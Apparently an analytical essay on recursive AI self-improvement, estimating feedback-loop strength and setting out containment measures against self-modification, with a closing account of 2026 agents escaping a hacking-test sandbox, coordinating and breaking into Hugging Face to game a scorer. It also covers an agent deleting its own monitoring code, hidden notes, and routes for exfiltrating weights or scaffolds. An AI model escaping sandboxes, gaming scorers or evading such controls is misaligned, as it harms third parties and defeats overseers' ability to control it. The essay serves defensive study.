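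Progress on a single test can also be very fast. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems' success rate on it rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Yet in November 2026, AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

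Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to continue, because AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check. Researchers can quickly measure whether an optimised program runs faster, but they may need a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

By the time a system does most intellectual work about as well as a professional, it will probably be far better than any professional at the tasks that are easiest to check. The term "human-level" describes average ability, which is a poor guide to the few skills that containment depends on. One of the most important is finding security holes, which is easy to check because an attack either gets in or fails. The billing agent might be worse than a junior engineer at tracing an odd fault across three systems and still be better than the firm's whole security team at breaking into them. A developer who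 wants to stop at human level therefore has to say which skills count, and may have to stop well before the system is a competent all-round professional.

### A model of the feedback

Self-improvement could still make AI progress much faster. People need time to test each new model and adapt their containment to it, and they would have less time if each model shortened the wait for the next one.

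Economists have a simple model of this. Let S be the level of AI software, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training computation. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, since doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas, since doubling S divides the growth rate by 2^β.

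While people do the research, R depends mostly on how many researchers a company hires. If AI does the research, R rises with S, because better software lets the same chips run more or better researchers. If R is proportional to S, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress then speeds up only if λ is greater than β. The table uses β = 1 and an assumed 12 months for the first doubling.

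| λ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

The first two or three doublings look much alike in all three cases, so it would be hard to distinguish the cases early on. With λ at 1.2, the formula makes S infinite after about 93 months, so it must stop describing reality some time before then. With λ at 0.8, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

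The assumption that R rises in proportion to S is strong. If people still do part of the work, R might rise only as S^a, with a below 1, and progress would speed up only if aλ is greater than β. With λ at 1.2 and a at 0.8, aλ is 0.96, and the loop that looked explosive in the table slows down instead.

### Estimates of the ratio

When AI does all the research, the outcome therefore depends on the ratio λ/β. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means a ratio above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model the process in more detail in a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Both papers rely heavily on the same earlier estimates, so the second adds little independent support for this conclusion.

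Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio differently. If software improves at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R. They assume research effort has tripled each year, and their preferred estimate is that algorithmic efficiency also triples each year. This makes the ratio 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down.

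Other listed estimates would change the ratio considerably. A gain of 2.5 times a year, which one group found for the first stage of training at the largest scale, gives a ratio of about 0.8. A tenfold gain, the highest estimate for the whole training process, gives about 2.1. The available data therefore can't show whether the ratio is above or below the threshold.

### Limits set by computing power

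More researchers may not help much if they all need the same chips. Eth and Davidson consider two such obstacles. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computation. They think a runaway loop could get around both, partly because better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments and training runs need.

However, experiments are a very large part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. If AI researchers need experiments as much as human researchers do, a million of them would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. An attempt to measure how far extra researchers can replace extra computation was inconclusive.

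Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(S, T) · T, where S is the level of the software and T is training computation. Once S is greater than T, better software adds nothing until the company trains with more computation, so a self-improvement loop confined to software would stall. They also suggest a less restrictive explanation, that researchers have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have ever more computation. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have looked for different algorithms.

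AI may also speed up only some parts of training. Suppose training has two stages that use equal resources, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second stage ten times as efficient makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the second stage needed no resources, the whole process would only be twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited gain a growth spurt, and from outside it could look like the start of an explosion.

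Peter Bentley of University College London argues in elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?* that continuous improvement also requires better hardware and demanding tests in real situations. He is right that software alone has limits, but those limits could be far above human level. Companies are also adding hardware every year, so a stall caused by a lack of hardware might not last.

### How much of the research AI does

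Anthropic says Claude writes over 80% of its merged code, but that figure doesn't show how much faster the company makes progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the constraint. If engineers spend 60% of their time writing code and 40% reviewing it, an AI that makes the writing twelve times faster makes the whole job only about 2.2 times faster.

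A second measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly all of it may be automated by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and six months is a short period to extrapolate from. AI also probably takes over the easier tasks first.

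OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" on schedule, and it plans to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026, *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*). OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to work on. OpenAI used its own measurements to judge that it had met the goal. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

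OpenAI also scores its models on a self-improvement index, where GPT-5.6 Sol reached 57.9% and GPT-5.5 reached 41.7%. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or how it weights them. The score therefore can't be read as the percentage of AI research a model can do.

The start-up Weco came closer to testing recursion. In July 2026, it reported that its agent AIDE² spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and that the result beat a version engineers had tuned for two years. According to Huxiu, the run produced seven successive improvements, and the gains carried over to tasks the agent had not seen. But Weco did not show that the improved agent was better at improving agents, and the feedback model depends on that.

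### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Anthropic's earlier estimates were all less than double the previous pace. According to thezvi, the estimate was at least 1.5 times the previous rate in the report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one on Haiku.

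With newer, unreleased models included, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, it judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

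These figures have several weaknesses. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. If progress was slow then, part of the doubling is only a return to normal. Outsiders also can't check the result properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would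 help others go faster.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered them with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had already criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey and for an argument that overlooked substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. The November findings support the second criticism, because most of the help came from AI assisting people.

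AI has probably made Anthropic's progress noticeably faster, but it is less certain that AI has doubled its speed. The definition of a fixed system allows all of this assistance as long as people review the lasting changes.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubling of pace could be a one-time increase or the start of continuing acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in staff, hardware or other outside inputs. They calculate that if the ratio λ/β is 1, this requires each extra point on the capabilities index to raise research effort by at least 15%.

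To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They assume that AI gave little or no benefit in February 2025, when the index was 16 points lower. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. In the model above, a is about 0.56 and would have to exceed 1.

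A loop of this strength can still speed up progress considerably. Every advance that people and new hardware produce leads to a further advance 0.56 times as large, which leads to another 0.56 times as large as that, and so on. If outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the rate it would have had without the loop. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if staff and hardware stopped growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* likewise says that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and that amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

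The conclusion that the loop is too weak is fragile, though. If algorithms really become ten times as efficient each year while research effort triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. That estimate also averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest points may have been worth more. The twelvefold gain in the newer polls would be about 17% per point if it had taken 16 points, but the internal model behind it is probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figure is probably lower by an unknown amount.

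METR saw no clear sign that a shortage of ideas, computation or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident about this because it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Most forecasters had expected less acceleration than METR found. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

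### Evidence that would decide the premise

The clearest evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be a company whose progress kept accelerating while its staff and computing power stayed the same. No leading company is likely to hold both fixed on purpose, but a long chip shortage might create nearly the same conditions. A company could also run a randomised trial in which some research teams get the newest model and others keep the previous one. If one extra index point reliably led to more than 15% more research, that would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, at least with a ratio of 1. Researchers could test agents like AIDE² by giving the original and the improved version the same budget and the same third agent to work on, then comparing how much each improves it.

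Positive results in all of these would show that AI can drive its own development. They would only partly support the second premise, which is about a system that gains power by modifying itself, because people could still be approving every change. It also matters how much an agent can gain from changes it could make without its developer's help. To measure this, researchers could let a contained agent edit its own scaffold for several months, then compare its performance with that of the developer's next model in the original scaffold. If the self-modified agent performed much better, and its lead grew with each round, the premise would look right.

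The premise would be false if AI also outperformed professionals at the harder tasks, such as complex debugging and choosing research directions, while progress stayed close to the 16 to 18 points a year that human work and hardware can explain. It would also be false if nearly all the gains came from new models that people had trained and approved. The evidence so far points this way, since the Darwin Gödel Machine only caught up with good human engineering, while developers have kept releasing models that do better in almost any scaffold.

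## What preventing self-modification would require in practice

Developers release stronger models on purpose, but a fixed system must also stay unchanged between releases. The third premise is that developers can ensure this by blocking every lasting change to the system or its successor until a person has reviewed it.

The billing agent could bring about such a change in several ways. It could alter its own weights, scaffold or stored memory. It could influence its successor by contributing training data, tests or code, or by starting a training run itself. It could set up a copy of itself on machines that the firm doesn't control. It could also advise people to make the change, and they might follow that advice.

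Computer security offers measures against most of these, but many of those measures are designed to keep intruders out and secrets in, and an agent can modify itself without anything entering or leaving the system. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, point out that disconnecting a computer from every network does not protect its hardware or test data from an AI already running on it.

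They sort containment measures by how burdensome they are. Light measures are about as burdensome as adopting a new software library. Medium ones noticeably slow the AI or the people developing it, and heavy ones severely reduce the AI's usefulness, for example by allowing it to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. A year later, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by the same three authors, predicted that responsible researchers would accept measures that kept costs within the same order of magnitude. This limit is generous, since a measure that triples the cost of running an AI would still fall within it.

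### Weights

Most firms rent access to a model from its developer and never hold the weights themselves. Whatever a firm's agent sends reaches the developer's servers only as text to respond to, so a billing agent, for example, can't change its own weights unless it breaks into the developer's systems. Preventing self-modification is harder for the developer, because its own coding agents may maintain the systems that store and load the weights.

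The basic protection is to give each program its own login credentials and only the permissions it needs. The server that runs the model can read the weight files but not write to them, and the agent's account can't open them at all. To detect tampering, the developer computes a cryptographic checksum of the weight files, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one weight changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A machine that reads two gigabytes a second can check a terabyte of weights in about eight minutes, so the developer could do this every night. The correct fingerprint and the program that checks it have to be on a machine the agent can't write to, because otherwise an agent that changed the weights could change the fingerprint too.

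The check must also cover everything the server loads. Engineers often adjust a model by loading a small file of extra weights, called an adapter, alongside the main weights file. An agent that added an adapter would leave the main file and its fingerprint unchanged.

A software flaw could let an agent make changes it isn't permitted to make. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to get high scores in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code. The AI might do the same, then use a second bug, in the software that runs the game, to run code on the server. An AI might also exploit a flaw in its own program by "thinking about" a number too large for the memory set aside for it. Such a change would alter the running program but not the stored files, so the nightly checksum would miss it. Regularly restarting the model from verified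 files would remove the change, unless the AI had also reached the hardware's built-in software. Such flaws are common. When Babcock and colleagues looked up the leading products for isolating programs, every one had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

Closing some of these gaps requires better chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI chips that run only approved code and can prove to another machine what they are running. This draft standard comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. It reports that current chips fall short in several ways and that new hardware features take years to develop.

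Apart from the chips, these measures are light containment. The developer mainly gives up a model that learns on the job by adjusting its weights. But the measures don't show whether an approved update is safe. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes large models as grown more than designed, and says researchers may understand individual mechanisms without being able to explain the whole. Two engineers who approve a new set of weights have to rely on its test results, because they can't understand the change by reading the weights.

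### Scaffold

People can read changes to the scaffold, and the firm can use digital signatures to ensure that they review each one. An engineer reviews a version of the agent's instructions, permissions and code, then signs it with a secret key that stays on a separate device. Before the agent starts, a launch program checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects any version that has changed since it was signed. The agent can still draft improvements to its own scaffold, but it can't apply them without the key. If the launch program requires signatures from two engineers, one careless or dishonest engineer can't approve a change alone.

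The agent must not have access to the logs or to the part of the launch program that checks signatures, because an agent may remove the code that monitors it, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

Signatures also make alarms more useful. The 2017 guidelines distinguish alarms that respond to an AI's thoughts, such as a plan to deceive its developers, from technical alarms that respond to facts about how it runs, such as a change to its code. Developers can build technical alarms without understanding how the AI thinks. But the guidelines warn that people may ignore or disable an alarm that keeps going off for no good reason. If the agent makes 200 legitimate edits in a morning, an alarm that responds to every edit will soon be useless, while one that responds only to attempts to start unsigned code should rarely go off.

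Reviewing everything the agent runs would take much more work, because a coding agent writes and runs small programs all day. Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by dividing the developer's network. They keep the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", where only tested and signed code can run and nobody can program interactively. AI-written experiments run elsewhere, in confined environments with few privileges. The model runs inside the enclave and outputs text, so it can test a repair immediately without running unreviewed code next to its weights. If the firm deletes the confined environment after every job, this also deletes the scripts.

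But the billing software has to persist, and the agent could use it to hide the kind of helper program described earlier. A rule that the agent can run the product's code only in tests would block most of this, but it would make some faults harder to track down.

### Memory kept between tasks

The simplest way to control memory is to let it expire. The firm can delete the agent's notes at the end of each job, or after a week unless a person renews them. The 2017 guidelines list a similar step, preventing an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, as a medium measure.

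Forgetting raises the firm's computing bill. If the agent does 1,000 jobs a day and spends five extra minutes on each one relearning what it knew yesterday, the firm pays for about 83 more hours of computing every day, the equivalent of three or four agents working around the clock. The firm can reduce this by having people approve the most useful notes, such as a description of how the billing system fits together, and signing them in the same way as the scaffold.

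The firm can check whether the stored notes are changing the agent's behaviour by giving it the same jobs twice, once with the notes and once without. If the agent skips a test only when it has the notes, someone can look for the note responsible. This works only for situations that those jobs include.

Notes that the agent keeps outside its official memory are harder to find. The 2016 paper warns that an AI might recover deleted files from a disk's free space or otherwise store information that persists between tests. The billing agent doesn't need to do this, since it can leave notes in code comments, file names or replies to customer complaints and read them next month. The firm can't delete its billing code every week, and if it used a program to remove the agent's comments, human programmers would lose the explanations too. Expiring memory is therefore much better at preventing the slow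 buildup of unintended habits than at stopping an agent that deliberately hides notes.

### Data, tests and code for a successor

OpenAI has reported an example of this route from its own research. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the company reports that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for GPT-5.3-Codex, that the agent also proposed fixes, and that early versions of the model helped improve the training of later ones. If people decided which fixes to use, this is compatible with a system that cannot modify itself, but it still gives the agent many opportunities to influence later models.

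Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system designs its own successors, but that research agents already have insider-level access to developers' most sensitive code, data and models. They warn that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future AI systems. A misaligned agent could do the same without an outside attacker.

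The basic measure for training data is a record of who or what produced each item, along with the date and model version. The system that collects the data should write the record, because an agent could otherwise label its own work as human. With these records, the developer can leave out an agent's contributions or, if the agent later turns out to be misaligned, find every model trained on them. The records don't keep bad data out by themselves, and repairing the damage might mean retraining those models.

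Graders, the programs or models that score answers during training, need stricter protection. Training pushes the new model towards whatever the grader rewards, so one changed line in a grader could have more influence than thousands of bad examples. Developers can keep graders and final tests in a separate repository that the agent can't read or write. But then the agent can't help write tests, which is some of the most useful work it could do. As a compromise, the agent could draft tests for its successor, with two people approving them, while people write a smaller final set themselves.

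Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all data from outside the developer in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing what the screening flags. They concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably detect malicious data from a sophisticated attacker. Their rule also covers only outside data, so it would not apply to work the agent produces inside the developer.

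Reading a sample of the agent's contributions can easily miss tampering. Suppose the agent has contributed a million training records and tampered with 250 of them. An engineer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one bad record. For a 95% chance, the engineer would have to read about 12,000 records, which takes 200 hours at a minute each, and would still have to recognise the bad record as bad. Developers can also train two small models, one with the agent's contributions and one without, and compare their behaviour. This could reveal a large effect, but it might miss one that shows up only in a large model or in rare situations.

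### New training runs

Training takes a lot of computation, which is fairly easy to measure. The developer can set a quota on how much computation an account can use and require two people to approve anything above it. The quota has to apply to all copies of the agent together, or a hundred copies could pool a hundred quotas.

A quota that prevents large training runs may still allow an agent to make significant changes to a small model. A quota of eight H100 chips for one day would allow about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the practical speed given earlier for that chip. In 2025, OpenAI's computers for running models could do about 60,000 times as much in a day, so the agent could not train a leading model from scratch. But by a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of data, so the quota would be enough to retrain a model with 27 billion weights, the size of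 the one that edited its own weights in Fan and Liu's experiment, on about a billion tokens.

The agent could also disguise training as something else, such as a long series of software tests. The records of the program that assigns chips to jobs would then look normal. A monitoring program could look for the pattern of training, which keeps chips busy for hours and writes large files of weights at regular intervals. A separate power meter would show whether the chips were doing more work than the records listed.

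This measure hardly affects the billing firm, because its agent has no reason to train anything. Small training runs are a large part of an AI developer's research, though, and a quota low enough to be safe would stop much of it. The developer could instead let agents train small models freely but automatically delete each model unless someone approves keeping it. Agents could still learn which methods work, and that knowledge would reach the successor through their reports.

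### Copies on outside machines

All the measures described so far depend on controlling the machines the AI runs on. A copy on a rented server has no signature check, quota or expiring memory, and its developer can't switch it off. No one can reliably get a leaked model back, either. The American research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

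The best technical barrier is the limit on outgoing data mentioned earlier, enforced in hardware. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, so copying them out at one gigabyte a day would take 1,000 days. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, but the 1,000-day figure assumes conditions that an attacker would try to change.

| Situation | Time to copy out the model |
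|---|---|
| One terabyte, with a limit of one gigabyte a day | 1,000 days |
| Each weight rounded to half a byte | 500 days |
| Each weight rounded to a quarter of a byte | 250 days |
| Limit raised to ten gigabytes a day | 100 days |
| A second channel without a limit, at 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| The second channel, and weights rounded to half a byte | less than 5 days |
| The agent can use only 1% of the permitted traffic | about 270 years |

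A second channel would weaken a limit on outgoing data more than compression would. Rounding each weight to half a byte often does little damage to a model, but further rounding does more, and rounding is unlikely to cut the time needed to copy the model out by a factor of a hundred. A forgotten maintenance connection could easily do that, even at a speed that would be slow for home internet. A person with a pocket-sized drive could carry out the whole model in an afternoon. How well the limit works therefore depends on how well the developer keeps track of every cable, device and visitor.

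Replacing the model often would also help. If the developer installs new weights every 100 days and deletes the old ones, a thief copying weights at the basic rate never gets more than a tenth of any one model. Developers usually want to keep old models, though, and would have to store them just as securely.

A low limit on outgoing data is practical only if the model doesn't have to send out much, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5 comes to roughly 85 terabytes of text. Much of that is the model's own working, which doesn't have to leave the enclave. But even if customers received only 1% of it, the service would send out about 850 gigabytes a day. Spread over 100 sites, that is 8.5 gigabytes per site, enough for a thief at one site to copy a terabyte of weights within four months if nobody noticed what the traffic contained.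 If the copies of the model at all 100 sites coordinated to send different parts, they would need little more than a day. The one-gigabyte limit therefore suits a model that does research inside a company much better than one that millions of people use.

RAND consulted 32 experts on AI and security, who disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm it. The calculation suggests that both groups may be right about different systems.

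An agent may also be able to leave without its weights. A ten-megabyte scaffold passes through a limit of one gigabyte a day in about 14 minutes. Outside, the scaffold could run on a model that anyone can download, or on a rented one that someone else pays for. This copy could be quite capable, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's improved scaffold kept much of its advantage when the researchers changed the model inside it. The agent could also use the daily limit to send out about 200 million tokens of worked examples, which could help someone train an imitation of the original model. The limit makes it much harder to steal an exact copy, but does little to prevent these substitutes.

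### Where developers stand on security

RAND's report describes five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers that a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | A few monitored systems hold all copies of the weights; outside experts review security |
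| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Several people authorise sensitive access; frequent checks against a trusted configuration; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output; isolated storage; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights; eight independent layers |

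Developers don't publish their own ratings on this scale, according to *Security*, an undated talk on the website of FAR.AI, a research organisation. The speaker estimates that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps beginning on SL4. If this one person's estimate is right, most are just reaching the level where defences begin against insiders, which include any coding agent with access to a developer's systems. The hardware limit in the calculation above doesn't appear until SL4.

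RAND's levels are also an imperfect guide to preventing self-modification, because the report covers theft of the weights and excludes tampering with them. A developer could reach SL4 and still let its agents rewrite their own scaffolds, or it could have perfect control over scaffolds and memory but keep the weights on a poorly protected server.

According to RAND, SL5 was not possible in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, while OpenAI plans to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned AI as a kind of insider threat and expect many of the same defences to work against it, but they don't yet include any measures specifically for it.

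### Changes that people make on the agent's advice

Suppose the billing agent reports that it could finish jobs faster if it had permission to edit its launch program. The report may be true, and an engineer with a deadline may grant the permission. Every signature and permission check then works as intended, because the engineer has the authority to grant it. A technical measure that always blocked such changes would also prevent people from maintaining the system.

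Even an honest agent might give the same advice, and following it would often be sensible. Babcock and colleagues also worry that an action that releases an AI, such as plugging in a device, could look harmless to someone who doesn't understand its significance. They are somewhat reassured that only a few people need to deal directly with an AI in a laboratory, so the developer can choose and train them carefully. At the billing firm, however, everyone who reads the agent's messages might act on them.

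The firm can at least slow such changes down. It can make special permissions expire after a day and require approval from someone who doesn't share the engineer's deadline. Comparing the agent's current permissions with its original ones each month would show any gradual expansion that nobody noticed while approving each step. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which has long required firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they use. A named supervisor has a personal reason to ask questions about the system, but also needs enough time to get them answered.

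That time is getting scarcer. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. An engineer who used to review code for an hour a day would need eight hours to review eight times as much with the same care. In an essay summarised by ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher, Dario Amodei warns that rapid retraining also makes it harder to keep up with other measures such as data filtering, isolation and monitoring, so mistakes in setting them up become more likely.

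Reviewers are fairly good at catching changes that don't belong. If a repair to the tax calculation also opens a network connection, requests a new permission or edits a test, a program can flag it and an engineer can ask why. Engineers can also test many of the agent's claims by running the code. Reviewers are much worse at noticing a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, or a danger that appears only when several harmless changes are combined. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar weakness in AI chips, where an attacker can extract data by combining operations that are each permitted.

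If a reviewer catches 90% of deliberate flaws, an agent that tries seven times has a better than even chance of getting at least one through. With a second reviewer who is just as good and makes independent mistakes, the agent would need about 69 tries for an even chance. Failed attempts may have no consequences for the agent, because all programmers make mistakes and nobody shuts down an agent over an ordinary bug. Shutting the system down after the first escape attempt would greatly reduce the risk, but only if people recognise the attempt as deliberate.

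An AI reviewer could provide that second opinion at much lower cost. It shouldn't be a copy of the agent, which would share its blind spots. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption devices from two different suppliers on each connection between sites, so that one supplier's mistake doesn't expose the data. For the same reason, a reviewing model from another developer would be better. But they also warn that attackers can write code to mislead an AI that reviews it.

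Advice about research is even harder to review. If an agent recommends one training method over another, people may need weeks of experiments to find out whether it was right to, and longer to discover whether the method had other effects on the successor. They can ask the agent for its reasons, try the alternative on a small scale, or get a second recommendation from an unrelated model, but none of these would reliably reveal that the agent had left out a better option that it didn't want people to try.

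### Security and usefulness

The cost of preventing self-modification depends heavily on what the agent is for. Suppose the billing agent does 1,000 jobs a day and 1% of them involve lasting changes to the agent or its successor. If two engineers each spend half an hour reviewing every such change, the reviews take ten hours of staff time a day. The other 990 jobs need only the checks that the firm would apply to any billing software. Read-only weights, signed configurations, expiring notes and a small computing quota would keep the system reasonably fixed, at a cost that Babcock and colleagues would call medium.

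Now suppose the company that makes the billing firm's model uses the same agent for 1,000 jobs a day, all on training code, tests and data for its next model. Reviewing them in the same way would take 1,000 hours a day, or about 125 engineers working full time. The company could review only the riskiest tenth, with about 13 engineers, but would then need a reliable way to identify it. Rules that are a moderate inconvenience for the billing firm would therefore be heavy containment for the developer.

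Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as one compromise, dividing the work between models. The most capable model stays in its enclave and sends out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models carry out elsewhere. This reduces both the data leaving the enclave and the strongest model's direct access to anything outside the enclave. It also wastes some of that model's ability, since it can't debug an experiment itself, and people still have to judge whether the plans are good.

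Stricter rules can even reduce security. Babcock and colleagues warn that if containment is too awkward, a researcher may break an important part of it to get around a limitation. If the billing firm requires two signatures for every note about a broken server, its engineers may start sharing their keys, and then two signatures on the launch program are only weak evidence that two people approved it. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens.

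No agreed rules settle these choices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like. A developer could sign its agents' scaffolds and lock its graders within weeks, since both use ordinary tools. Secure chips and isolated buildings would take years, and finding enough people to read the changes might take just as long.

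## How well limits on AI agents held in 2026

In 2026, AI agents got past their developers' limits several times, though most of those limits were weaker than the ones just described. Most of the known cases happened during tests of hacking ability, in which testers switch off some of an agent's usual safeguards and tell it to break into a practice target. These cases are evidence about the first premise, that people can stop a fixed system and recover from what it does, and the third, that developers can keep a system fixed.

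### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models, including an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

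Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They could already produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found them. The attack therefore did not improve their scores.

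The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customer data.

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the hacking test but decided they didn't need to stop it. When the agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July, the security team rebuilt it without realising what the board was for. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

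Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved only after a separate alert on 19 July, about six days after the main attack had ended. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, but does not know why so many stopped together. Hugging Face had replaced some of the stolen credentials, but OpenAI did not stop the attack, because it didn't yet know about it.

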